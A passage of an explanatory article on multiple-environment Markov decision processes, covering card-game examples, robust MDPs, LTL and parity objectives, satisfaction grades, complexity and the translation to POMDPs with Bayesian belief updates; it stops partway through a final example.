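# Multiple-environment Markov decision processes with temporal-logic objectives

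## Several candidate models, one of them true and hidden

A multiple-environment Markov decision process (MEMDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making in which the decision-maker has several candidate descriptions of how the world responds to actions. Exactly one is true, but the decision-maker is not told which. The candidates have the same possible situations and available actions but differ in the probabilities with which an action leads from one situation to the next. The usual task is to find a single rule of behaviour that works well under every candidate. Most of the theory comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that studies how to prove that systems behave as they should and how to build controllers that provably do.

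### Markov decision processes and policies

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) gives one description of the world. It is a triple (Q, A, δ), where Q is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and δ is a transition function that gives a probability distribution δ(q, a) over next states for each state q and action a. When the decision-maker takes action a in state q, δ(q, a)(q′) is the probability of moving to q′. This probability depends only on q and a, not on earlier events, which is what "Markov" means. In a model of a chronic illness, for example, the states might be the patient's possible conditions, the actions the available treatments, and δ(q, a) the probability of each condition at the next visit.

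A run is an infinite sequence q₀ a₀ q₁ a₁ q₂ … of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. A history is a finite prefix of a run, ending in a state. A policy σ (many papers say "strategy") maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. A pure policy never randomises, and a memoryless policy depends only on the last state of the history. Under a fixed policy σ, the probability of a history is a product with two factors per step: the probability that σ picks the action, and the probability under δ of the next state. These products determine the probability of any event about whole runs, such as "the run eventually reaches state W".

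When the decision-maker knows δ, some pure memoryless policy is optimal for many goals, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues recall in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). This is because the current state contains everything that bears on the future. With several candidates for δ, the history also matters, because it is evidence about which candidate is true.

### The definition and where it comes from

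*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) defines an MEMDP as a tuple (Q, A, E, (δ_e)), where E is a finite, non-empty set of environments and (Q, A, δ_e) is an MDP for each e in E. One environment is in force throughout. The decision-maker sees every state, remembers every action and knows all the functions δ_e, but does not know which environment is in force. A policy is therefore still a map from histories to distributions over actions, and e is not among its inputs. The same policy generally has a different probability of success in each environment, and the aim is to make all of these probabilities high at once.

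The environments may assign different probabilities to the same transition, and a transition that is impossible under one δ_e can be possible under another. Much of the theory depends on this second difference.

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model. Its motivating example is a set of guidelines for a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients, each with its own stochastic model of how patients respond. Doctors cannot diagnose which population a patient belongs to. The treatment may react to what happens to the patient, and it should bring the patient to a good state with high probability in either case. The definition does not require the doctor to ever identify the population. Raskin and Sankur also allow for designers who could tell the environments apart but would rather not, for instance because designing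 several policies costs too much.

Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, later described other uses. When domain experts disagree about the dynamics of a system, each expert's opinion can be one environment. Other examples are guessing a password that does not change and controlling a robot that does not know where a stationary obstacle is. An environment can also represent an opponent. If the opponent follows one of finitely many known randomised policies with finite memory, each policy gives one transition function. Closely related models are called hidden-model MDPs, multi-model MDPs and concurrent MDPs. Raskin (2026), in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, surveys the results since 2014.

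In an MEMDP, the decision-maker knows every candidate model in advance but not which one applies. This differs from reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn the dynamics from scratch. Raskin and Sankur draw the contrast with the multi-armed bandit problem, a standard case in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout distributions and wants to find the best one without losing too much along the way.

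### Two card games

*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) explains the model with two games. In the first, somebody removes one card from a standard deck of 52 and the player has to name it. The player can sample the deck by looking at the top card, putting it back and reshuffling. A guess ends the game with a win or a loss, and a player who never guesses also loses.

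With a deck of three cards, the game fits in a small table. In state D, the player chooses an action. In states 1, 2 and 3, the corresponding card has just come up. W and L are the winning and losing states, which the run never leaves. In environment eᵢ, card i is missing.

| State and action | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, sample | 2 or 3, each 1/2 | 1 or 3, each 1/2 | 1 or 2, each 1/2 |
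| D, guess 1 | W | L | L |
| D, guess 2 | L | W | L |
| D, guess 3 | L | L | W |
| 1, 2 or 3, any action | D | D | D |

A good policy is to sample until two different cards have come up, then name the third. After the first draw, each draw shows the other remaining card with probability 1/2, so the player needs three draws on average. The policy fails only if the same card comes up forever, which has probability 0, so it wins with probability 1 in all three environments.

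In the second game, somebody adds a second copy of one card to the deck, and the player has to name that card. The full version has 53 cards, but Bordais and Raskin reduce it to two types of card. In environment e₁ the deck has two copies of type 1 and one of type 2, and in e₂ it has one copy of type 1 and two of type 2.

| State and action | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| D, sample | 1 with probability 2/3, 2 with 1/3 | 1 with probability 1/3, 2 with 2/3 |
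| D, guess 1 | W | L |
| D, guess 2 | L | W |
| 1 or 2, any action | D | D |

The paper's diagram has one more parameter, the chance that a request for another draw ends in a forced guess. It is 0 in the example, so the player can sample for as long as they like.

A natural policy is to sample an odd number of times and name the type that came up more often. This gives the right answer with probability 2/3 after one draw, 20/27 (about 0.74) after three, and 192/243 (about 0.79) after five. With enough draws, the player can bring the probability as close to 1 as they want, but no policy reaches 1.

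### Revealing transitions, knowledge and distinguishing pairs

The two games look much alike but differ in the kind of evidence a draw provides. Chatterjee and colleagues call a transition (q, a, q′) revealing if it is possible in some environments and impossible in others, that is, if the set K of environments e with δ_e(q, a)(q′) > 0 is smaller than E. Anyone who observes a revealing transition can rule out every environment outside K with certainty.

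The knowledge after a history is the set of environments in which every transition of that history is possible. In the missing-card game, it starts as {e₁, e₂, e₃}. If card 1 comes up, it is not the missing card, so the knowledge becomes {e₂, e₃}. If card 1 comes up again, the knowledge stays the same. Once card 3 comes up, the knowledge shrinks to {e₂}, and the player can safely name card 2 as the missing card.

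Once the player rules out an environment, it stays ruled out, so the set of possible environments can only shrink. Van der Vegt and colleagues build their algorithm on this fact. In their password example, a four-digit code gives 10,000 environments, and each rejected attempt permanently removes exactly one. If the system changed its code between attempts, the player would learn nothing from a rejection about the next attempt.

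In the duplicate-card game, sampling never shrinks the knowledge from {e₁, e₂}, because both types of card can come up in both environments. The only revealing transitions follow a guess, when the game is already over. The draws are still informative, because the odds differ between the environments. Bordais and Raskin call a state-action pair (q, a) distinguishing for two environments e and e′ if δ_e(q, a) and δ_e′(q, a) are different distributions. State D and the sampling action form such a pair, since the odds are 2 to 1 in one environment and 1 to 2 in the other.

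A card of type 1 is twice as likely under e₁ as under e₂, and the reverse holds for type 2. A sequence of draws with k more cards of type 1 than of type 2 is therefore 2ᵏ times as probable under e₁ as under e₂. This ratio can become very large, but it is always finite, so no policy wins with probability 1. Any sequence of draws after which the player might guess has positive probability in both environments, and any guess is wrong in one of them.

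Every revealing transition starts from a distinguishing pair, because a distribution that allows q′ cannot equal one that excludes it. But a distinguishing pair need not have a revealing transition, as the duplicate-card game shows. Whether a pair is distinguishing also depends on which two environments are compared. In the missing-card game, "guess 1" in state D separates e₁ from e₂ and from e₃, but it does not separate e₂ from e₃, because the guess loses in both.

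### Why the environment has to stay fixed

Sampling helps in the duplicate-card game because the same deck produces the draws and determines whether the guess is right. Robust MDPs, an older and larger family of models for uncertain probabilities, often don't keep the probabilities fixed in this way.

A robust MDP has a set of possible transition functions, called the uncertainty set, and an adversary, usually called "nature", who picks from it to hurt the decision-maker. Suilen and colleagues classify these models by whether the uncertainty set is rectangular and whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice at one state, or at one state-action pair, does not restrict the choices elsewhere. Under static uncertainty, the adversary must repeat its earlier choice whenever the run returns to the same place, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose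 again at each visit. They classify MEMDPs as static and, in general, not rectangular, because nature's choices must together form a single δ_e. Interval MDPs, the best-known robust model in verification, are rectangular in the strongest sense, because each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound and the adversary picks any distribution within the bounds separately for every state-action pair.

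Now let an adversary of the dynamic kind into the duplicate-card game, one who may switch between δ_e₁ and δ_e₂ at every step after seeing the player's action. If the player guesses 1, the adversary applies e₂. If the player guesses 2, the adversary applies e₁. Every guess loses, and so does never guessing, so the player wins with probability 0 whatever the policy. The draws are worthless, since the adversary can produce them from either deck and is not bound by them afterwards. An interval MDP with the bounds 0 and 1 on each guess has the same outcome. (Some definitions, including the one in the survey, require lower bounds above 0 for transitions that can occur. With a small floor η in place of 0, the player wins with probability η at best.)

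The timing of the adversary's choice also matters. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes adversaries who choose after seeing the state and the action, after seeing the state but before the action, and before seeing the state. If the adversary must choose before the player acts, the player can guess by tossing a coin and win half the time. The player cannot do better, because an adversary who knows the policy picks the environment in which the likelier guess is wrong. Choosing before seeing the state makes no difference in this game, since the adversary can always foresee when the run will be back in D.

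| When the adversary picks the transition function | Best probability of winning that the player can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Once, before the run | arbitrarily close to 1 |
| At every step, before the player's action | 1/2 |
| At every step, after the player's action | 0 |

For the first row, Bordais and Raskin use the law of large numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, shows how quickly the error probability falls. After n draws, the more frequent type is the wrong answer with probability at most e^(−n/18), where e is here the base of the natural logarithm. So 83 draws are enough to win with probability 0.99 in both environments, and 125 for 0.999.

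The adversary can make the player lose by choosing only once, provided they choose separately for each state-action pair. The environments differ in three rows of the duplicate-card table (sampling, guessing 1 and guessing 2). Choosing each row independently gives 2³ = 8 transition functions, whereas the MEMDP has two. In two of the eight, both guesses lose, which cannot happen with an actual deck. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. The player's best guarantee is the same against an adversary who chooses afresh after every action as against one who chooses once from the enlarged set of all combinations.

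His notes also give an example that measures how much the player loses when the adversary can change models. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. The two models differ in which action leads to the good state. If the model is fixed, the player can toss a coin to choose the first action, learn the model from the result, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, this guarantees an expected total of about 4.29. If the adversary may switch models before each action, the player can do no better than toss a coin every time, for an expected total of about 2.37. Grand-Clément writes that "there is no value in learning" against such an adversary.

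Raskin and Sankur made the same criticism in 2014 of earlier work that treated the choices at each round as independent. They argued that such methods ignore what the history shows about the system and tend to give "overly pessimistic" guarantees. In the example of the robot with the unknown obstacle, an MEMDP has one environment for each possible position of the obstacle. An interval MDP cannot express that a collision in one place rules out a collision in another, so the adversary can in effect put an obstacle in all the candidate places at once, and a route that is safe in reality may look hopeless.

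The pessimism is sometimes appropriate, for instance when conditions drift during a run. It also makes the computation much easier. When the adversary's choices at different state-action pairs do not interact, an algorithm can compute the worst case for each pair separately and update the value of one state at a time, almost as in an ordinary MDP. If one of a finite set of candidates is true throughout, this procedure still gives a valid lower bound on what a policy can guarantee, but the bound can be loose. In the duplicate-card game it is 0, although the player can guarantee a value arbitrarily close to 1 by playing long enough.

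## Temporal-logic objectives and the grades of satisfying them

In both card games, success means reaching one state, W. Most controllers must also meet requirements that apply throughout a run. A delivery robot, for example, should never hit anything and should keep making deliveries. To ask whether one policy can do this in every environment, we must specify which runs count as successes and how reliably the policy must produce them.

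### Reachability, safety and parity

An objective is a set of runs. The reachability objective for a set T of states contains the runs that visit T. The safety objective for T contains the runs that never leave T. A run fails to reach T exactly when it stays outside T forever, so the complement of a reachability objective is a safety objective. A finite prefix of a run can be enough to show that the run satisfies a reachability objective or violates a safety objective.

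No finite part of a run determines whether a robot "keeps delivering". For such tasks, Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, define objectives that depend only on what happens infinitely often. A Büchi objective requires the run to visit a set B infinitely often, and a co-Büchi objective requires it to visit states outside a set C only finitely often. Parity objectives generalise both. Each state has a natural number as its priority, and a run succeeds if the smallest priority it visits infinitely often is even. Assigning priority 0 to states in B and 1 to all others gives the Büchi objective, while assigning 2 to states in C and 1 to all others gives the co-Büchi objective. Adding 1 to every priority gives the complement of an objective.

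Reachability can also be expressed as a parity objective if the target states are sinks, which a run never leaves. In the card games, W gets priority 0 and every other state gets 1, so a player who samples forever fails, which matches the rules. For safety, the forbidden states become sinks with priority 1 and all other states get 0.

Some papers, such as *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024), use Rabin objectives instead of parity objectives. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs (E₁, F₁), …, (E_d, F_d) of sets of states, and a run succeeds if, for at least one j, it visits E_j only finitely often and F_j infinitely often. Every parity objective can be written as a Rabin objective with one pair for each even priority k, where E contains the states of priority below k and F contains the states of priority k. A Rabin objective can also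 be converted to a parity objective on a somewhat larger model, so the two are equally expressive.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets engineers state a requirement as a formula instead of writing down priorities by hand, which few would want to do. The formula is built from atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "a delivery is taking place". A labelling L assigns to each state q the set L(q) of propositions that are true there. A run q₀ a₀ q₁ a₁ … produces an infinite word L(q₀) L(q₁) …, and the formula is true or false of that word.

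*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) gives the usual grammar. A formula is "true", a proposition, a negation ¬φ, a conjunction φ ∧ ψ, or one of two temporal forms. X φ means that φ holds from the next position on. φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or at some later position, and that φ holds at every position before that. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ. Nesting them gives GF a, "a holds infinitely often", and FG a, "from some point on, a always holds". With a for a delivery and b for a collision, the robot's duties are

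G¬b ∧ GF a,

or "always not b, and infinitely often a".

### From a formula to a parity automaton

Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends on the whole run, while algorithms for MDPs work state by state. A deterministic parity automaton lets these algorithms handle LTL formulas by recording the relevant history in its current state. It has a finite set S of states, a starting state s₀, a function τ that gives the next state τ(s, ℓ) for each state s and letter ℓ, and a priority for each state. It accepts a word if the least priority occurring infinitely often is even. Some constructions put the priorities on transitions, but they can be moved to states with little overhead.

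The usual first step is to translate the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Each state represents a set of formulas that the rest of the word must satisfy. The automaton branches when there are several ways to satisfy them, and it accepts if some branch takes accepting transitions infinitely often. According to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), the automaton is at most exponentially larger than the formula.

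The automaton's nondeterministic choices are a problem for planning, however. For the formula FG a ∨ FG b, on words in which each letter is either a or b, a successful branch must at some point commit to "only a from here on" or "only b from here on". Whether that commitment is right depends on chance events that have not happened yet, and a policy can use only the past. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the words that satisfy this formula, but a deterministic parity automaton can do so for any LTL formula.

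Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017), in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, remove the choices by following all branches at once. They start from a limit-deterministic automaton, in which a branch has no choices left once it enters the part that contains the accepting transitions. The parity automaton keeps a list of the branches in that part, older ones first. At each letter it produces a priority:

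- 2i if the branch in position i passes an accepting transition;
- 2i − 1 if the branch in position i merges with an older one, which cancels the credit it had earned;
- the least of these numbers if several apply, and a large odd number if none does.

On the word aabbb…, a branch that committed to a produces a 2 at the second letter, then enters a dead state and stays in position 1. A branch that committed to b is in position 2 and produces a 4 at every further letter. The lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is 4, so the automaton accepts. If a and b alternate forever, each new branch fails at the next letter and merges with the dead one. Each merge produces a 3, so the automaton rejects.

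The limit-deterministic automaton can already be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and making it fully deterministic generally adds another exponential. Esparza and colleagues prove that for automata built from LTL formulas, the final size is still only doubly exponential, which is the best possible in the worst case. Deterministic Rabin automata have the same worst case, but *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (2018) describes them as the most compact deterministic type in practical use.

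Many formulas need far less. For G¬b ∧ GF a, three automaton states are enough.

| Automaton state | Priority | Letter with b | Letter with a but not b | Letter with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | 1 | failed | served | waiting |
| served | 0 | failed | served | waiting |
| failed | 1 | failed | failed | failed |

A single b leads to "failed" forever, where the only priority is 1. Without any b, priority 0 recurs exactly when a does.

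### The product with an MEMDP

Suppose the robot works from a depot and does not know which of two roads leads to the customer. In e₁, the left road leads there and the right road ends at a barrier. In e₂, the roads are swapped. The robot sometimes has to turn back even on the correct road. It can also take a shortcut, which is fast but dangerous in both environments.

| State and action | e₁ | e₂ |
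|---|---|---|
| depot, left | customer or depot, each 1/2 | depot |
| depot, right | depot | customer or depot, each 1/2 |
| depot, shortcut | customer 9/10, collision 1/10 | customer 9/10, collision 1/10 |
| customer or collision, any action | depot | depot |

The label of "customer" is {a}, that of "collision" is {b}, and that of "depot" is empty.

The product runs the automaton alongside the model. Its states are pairs (q, s) of a model state and an automaton state, its actions are those of the model, and the priority of (q, s) is that of s. In environment e, the transition probabilities are

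δ′_e((q, s), a)((q′, s′)) = δ_e(q, a)(q′) if s′ = τ(s, L(q′)), and 0 otherwise.

The run starts in (q₀, τ(s₀, L(q₀))). Only δ_e depends on the environment, and the automaton component follows the same rule in every environment, so the product is an MEMDP over the same set E.

In the example, five of the nine pairs are reachable: (depot, waiting), (customer, served), (collision, failed), (depot, failed) and (customer, failed). The depot appears twice because a robot that returns there after a collision can no longer satisfy the formula.

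Every history of the model extends to exactly one history of the product, and both have the same probability in each environment. Policies therefore correspond one to one, and a policy satisfies the LTL formula with probability x in environment e exactly when its counterpart satisfies the parity objective with probability x in e. To use a product policy in the original model, the robot runs the automaton as part of its memory, as *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes for a single MDP. A reachable transition of the product is revealing exactly when the corresponding transition of the model is, so the robot gets the same evidence about the environment in both. An algorithm for parity objectives on MEMDPs therefore also works for LTL objectives, and the automaton multiplies the number of states without adding environments.

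All this requires the labels to be a function of the visible state. Suppose a building is the customer's in e₁ and a forbidden zone in e₂, but looks the same from inside in both. After a visit, the automaton would be in "served" in one environment and in "failed" in the other. If the product made the true automaton state visible, a policy could infer the environment from it, which the real robot cannot do. If the product hid that state, it would be a process with partly hidden states rather than an MEMDP, and almost-sure parity is undecidable in general for such processes.

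The robot can work around this by using the history to compute what the automaton state would be under each environment and keeping the whole tuple. This multiplies the number of states by up to |S|^|E| and gives each environment its own parity objective, which is a different problem from the standard one. If the robot sees the label on arrival, the difficulty does not arise, because the label becomes part of the state and arriving at the building is a revealing transition.

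### End components and the 0-or-1 law

Whether a run satisfies a parity objective depends on what happens infinitely often, so it matters where the run can end up. An end component is a set of states and actions in which a run can stay forever and reach every state from every other. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, credit the concept to Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis. The concept is useful because, in a single MDP under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

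Inside an end component, the best probability of satisfying a parity objective is the same from every state, and it is either 0 or 1. It is 1 if the component contains an end component (possibly itself) whose least priority is even, because a policy can reach that end component with probability 1 and then choose at random among its actions forever, which visits all its states infinitely often with probability 1. Otherwise, a run that stays inside the original component settles, with probability 1, in an end component whose least priority is odd, and so violates the objective. This argument depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

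In the robot's product, (depot, waiting) and (customer, served), with the actions left and right, form an end component in both environments, that is, a common end component. Its least priority is 0, so its value is 1. Lowering the chance of getting through on the good road from 1/2 to 1/1000 would make deliveries rarer but leave the value at 1. Lowering that chance to 0 would destroy the component. The shortcut cannot belong to the component because it may lead to "failed", from which there is no way back.

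For a single MDP, this reduces parity to reachability. An algorithm finds the maximal end components, determines which parts of them have value 1, and computes the best probability of reaching one of those parts. The last step is a linear programme with one variable x_q per state. It minimises the sum of all x_q, where x_q is 1 in those parts, 0 in states that cannot reach them, and elsewhere at least Σ δ(q, a)(q′)·x_q′ for every action a. The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

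Running it on each environment separately does not solve an MEMDP, because the resulting policies may disagree. "Always go left" is optimal for the robot in e₁ but never delivers anything in e₂. The problem is worse in the duplicate-card game, where the player wins at once in each environment taken alone by naming the right card. In the MEMDP, the deck state and the card states form a common end component as long as the player keeps sampling, with value 0 in both environments. The player can stay there to collect evidence but must leave to win.

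### Sure, almost-sure, limit-sure

P(e, σ, φ) denotes the probability that policy σ satisfies objective φ in environment e. The grades of satisfaction differ in the condition they place on this probability and in the order of the quantifiers.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sure | Some σ satisfies φ on every run that is possible under σ, in every e |
| Almost-sure | Some σ has P(e, σ, φ) = 1 for every e |
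| Limit-sure | For every ε > 0, some σ has P(e, σ, φ) ≥ 1 − ε for every e |
| Threshold α | Some σ has P(e, σ, φ) ≥ α for every e |

Sure satisfaction allows no exceptions, not even runs of probability 0. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* that it can be analysed by replacing chance with an adversary, since the exact probabilities don't matter. The robot cannot meet this standard. If it avoids the shortcut, it could have to turn back every time, although this has probability 0. A policy that alternates between left and right meets the almost-sure standard in both environments, without the robot having to work out which one it is in.

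For safety objectives, the sure and almost-sure grades coincide, as Raskin and Sankur note. A run that violates safety does so after finitely many steps, and any possible finite history has positive probability.

In a single MDP, the almost-sure and limit-sure grades coincide for any parity objective because some pure memoryless policy is always optimal. With n states and m actions, there are at most mⁿ such policies, so the best achievable probability is the largest of finitely many numbers. If policies can satisfy the objective with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then one of these pure memoryless policies satisfies it with probability exactly 1.

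In an MEMDP, a finite list of candidate policies is no longer enough. Let σₙ be the policy that samples n times in the duplicate-card game and then names the most frequent card. As n grows, its probability of winning tends to 1 in every environment. But the sequence σ₁, σ₂, … converges to the policy that samples forever and never guesses, which wins with probability 0. The player can get arbitrarily close to certainty only by choosing in advance when to stop.

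Thresholds below 1 matter when even this is impossible. The universal value is the best probability that a policy can guarantee in the worst environment. In Bordais and Raskin's two-type game, it is 2/3 if the player must guess after the first draw, because the winning probabilities in the two environments add up to at most 4/3. Raskin and Sankur also allow a separate threshold for each environment.

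Deciding whether a policy can meet a threshold exactly is difficult when the universal value lies very close to it. The gap problem therefore allows a margin of error ε. Given α and ε, an algorithm must answer yes if some policy achieves α in every environment and no if no policy achieves α − ε in every environment. Otherwise, it may answer either way. In the one-draw game with ε = 0.01, the answer must be yes for α = 0.66 and no for α = 0.70. Both answers are acceptable for α = 0.67, since the value 2/3 lies between 0.66 and 0.67. An algorithm for the gap problem can also approximate the value by binary search. If the search starts with the interval between 0 and 1, ten calls with ε = 0.01 narrow it to an interval about 0.021 wide.

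### The card games, graded

The missing-card game with a full deck has 52 environments, one for each card that may be missing. The player samples until 51 different cards have appeared, then names the remaining one. While k of the 51 cards are still unseen, each draw shows a new one with probability k/51, so finding a new card takes 51/k draws on average. The expected total is 51 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/51), or about 230 draws, including 51 for the last card alone. The probability that the player is still sampling after 1,000 draws is below one in seven million.

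As with three cards, this policy wins almost surely. No policy wins surely, because the same card might come up every time, and a player who guesses after seeing only that card can be wrong.

The duplicate-card game uses 53 cards, so each draw gives the duplicated card with probability 2/53 and any other card with probability 1/53. As in the two-type version, drawing many times brings the player arbitrarily close to certainty but never rules out an environment, so the game is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

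As Chatterjee and colleagues explain, almost-sure winning relies on revealing transitions, while limit-sure winning may also rely on frequencies. Almost-sure satisfaction therefore depends only on which transitions each environment allows, so small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer as long as the possible transitions are correct. Limit-sure satisfaction can change with the probabilities. If both types of card were equally frequent in both environments and the rules for guessing stayed the same, the same transitions would be possible, but the draws would carry no information and the player could guarantee a winning probability of only 1/2.

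### Complexity classes

The complexity of these questions is how much time or memory an algorithm needs to answer them as the input grows. The input lists every environment in full.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.
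- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

P is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXPTIME, which is contained in EXPSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

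Suilen's overview of known results shows that complexity differs widely between related models. Deciding almost-sure reachability is in P for MDPs, PSPACE-complete for MEMDPs, and EXPTIME-complete for partially observable MDPs. Almost-sure parity is still in P for MDPs and in PSPACE for MEMDPs, but it is undecidable for partially observable MDPs.

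## The hidden model as a partially observable state

In an MEMDP, the decision-maker observes the state but not the environment. Operations researchers have studied decisions with hidden information since the 1960s, and their standard model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker receives an observation of the state instead of the state itself. An MEMDP is easy to translate into a POMDP, and the decision-maker can then use Bayes' rule to weigh evidence about the environment. But a POMDP also needs a prior probability for each environment, which the definition of an MEMDP does not include.

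### The translation

A POMDP consists of an MDP, a set of observations, and a function that assigns an observation to each state. If two states have the same observation, a policy can distinguish them only through what happens before or after.

Bordais and Raskin turn an MEMDP (Q, A, E, (δ_e)) into a POMDP as follows:

- The states are the pairs (q, e) in Q × E, and the actions are those in A.
- Action a leads from (q, e) to (q′, e) with probability δ_e(q, a)(q′), and never to a pair with a different environment.
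- The observation of (q, e) is q.

The two-type duplicate-card game has five visible states (D, 1, 2, W and L) and two environments, so its POMDP has ten states and five observations. The states (D, e₁) and (D, e₂) look the same to the player. In general, the POMDP consists of |E| copies of the state space with no transitions between them. The player always knows the position within the current copy, but not which copy the game is in.

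The histories of observations and actions in this POMDP are the same as the histories of the MEMDP, so the two models have the same policies. A policy succeeds from the starting state (q, e) with the same probability as it does from q in environment e. The POMDP additionally needs only an initial belief, a distribution over the starting states. Since q is visible, this belief is determined by a distribution b over the environments, called the prior.

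### Updating the belief

Suppose the player holds belief b, takes action a in state q and sees the next state q′. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in environment e is

b′(e) = b(e) · δ_e(q, a)(q′) / Σ_f b(f) · δ_f(q, a)(q′),

where f ranges over all environments. The denominator is the probability of seeing q′ under belief b.

Bordais and Raskin work this out for the duplicate-card game with the prior (1/4, 3/4), meaning the player believes card 2 is three times as likely as card 1 to be the duplicated one. If the first draw shows card 2, the products are 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12 for e₁ and 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2 for e₂. They sum to 7/12, so the belief in e₂ rises from 3/4 to 6/7. If the draw shows card 1, the products are 1/6 and 1/4, which sum to 5/12, and the belief in e₂ falls to 3/5.

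The calculation is simpler with odds, which start at 3 to 1 in favour of e₂ and become 3 · 2ᵏ to 1 after k more cards of type 2 than of type 1. The order of the draws doesn't matter. The expected belief after a draw equals the belief before it (here 7/12 · 6/7 + 5/12 · 3/5 = 3/4), so a player cannot expect the evidence to favour one side.

The belief changes only at distinguishing pairs, because elsewhere the factor δ_e(q, a)(q′) is the same for every environment and cancels. The policy's action probabilities also cancel, because they depend on the history but not on e. If the prior gives every environment positive weight, the environments with positive belief are exactly those in the player's knowledge. The belief therefore determines the knowledge and also gives the relative weights of the environments that remain.

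### Planning with beliefs

The visible state and the belief together determine how well the player can still do on average. This turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, the belief MDP. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, use it for reachability objectives whose targets are sinks. Applied to an MEMDP, their optimality equation is

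V(q, b) = max over a of Σ p(q′) · V(q′, b′),

where p(q′) is the probability of seeing q′ after action a, and b′ is the updated belief.

In one version of the duplicate-card game, the player must guess after a single draw, with the prior (1/4, 3/4). After card 1, which has probability 5/12, the better guess is right with probability 3/5. After card 2, which has probability 7/12, it is right with probability 6/7. The value is 5/12 · 3/5 + 7/12 · 6/7 = 3/4. The draw doesn't help, because the better guess is "2" in both cases. A second draw raises the value to 7/9, because two cards of type 1 in a row lower the odds of "2" against "1" to 3 to 4, which makes "1" the better guess.

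If the player may draw as often as they like, V is 1 at every belief, and the equation no longer identifies a good policy. At a belief that gives both environments positive weight, guessing wins with probability below 1, while drawing again leads to another belief with value 1. A player who always takes the action with the highest value therefore draws forever and never wins.

The belief MDP is also infinite, so the ordinary algorithms for finite MDPs do not apply to it directly. Even in this small game, the odds 3 · 2ᵏ take a different value for every integer k.

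### Worst case and average

Once there is a prior, the average over the environments is an alternative to the worst case as a score for a policy σ and an objective φ. Bordais and Raskin set the two values side by side:

- The universal value is the supremum over σ of the minimum over e of P(e, σ, φ).
- The prior value for b is the supremum over σ of Σ b(e) · P(e, σ, φ).

In the universal reading, an adversary who knows the policy picks the environment before the run. In the prior reading, the environment is drawn at random from the prior b, which the player knows.

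The best policy can differ greatly between the readings. In the game with a single draw and the prior (1/4, 3/4), always guessing 2 is optimal on average and wins with probability 3/4, but it never wins in e₁. Naming the card that came up wins with probability 2/3, the universal value, in both environments. In Raskin and Sankur's medical example, the first policy would correspond to a treatment that is chosen for the larger population of patients and fails everyone in the smaller one. Doctors may find that unacceptable even if they know the sizes of the two populations.

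The conflict disappears at value 1 if the prior gives every environment positive weight. Let d be the smallest of these weights, and let r(e) = 1 − P(e, σ, φ) be the probability that policy σ fails in environment e.

If r(e) ≤ ε for every e, the average failure Σ b(e) · r(e) is also at most ε. Conversely, if the average failure is at most d · ε, then b(e) · r(e) ≤ d · ε for every e, because the terms of the sum are nonnegative. Since b(e) is at least d, dividing by b(e) gives r(e) ≤ ε.

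With ε = 0, this proves that a policy satisfies the objective with average probability 1 exactly when it does so with probability 1 in every environment. Letting ε tend to 0 proves the same for limit-sure satisfaction. The argument works for any objective and any prior that gives every environment nonzero weight. Bordais and Raskin conclude that deciding almost-sure or limit-sure satisfaction has the same complexity whether the probability is averaged over the environments or considered in each one separately.

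If the average success probability over the environments is even slightly below 1, the success probability in one environment can be much lower. With prior weights of 1/4 and 3/4 on two environments, the average failure probability must be at most 0.0025 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.01 in each. If one environment has a weight of one in a million, a policy that always fails there can still have an average success probability of 0.999999.

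### One draw from unequal decks

A variant from the same paper separates the two readings further. In e₁, the deck has three cards of type 1 and two of type 2, so a draw shows type 1 with probability 3/5. In e₂, the deck has one card of type 1 and three of type 2, so this probability is 1/4. The player draws once and must then name the type with more copies, which is 1 in e₁ and 2 in e₂.

There are four pure policies.

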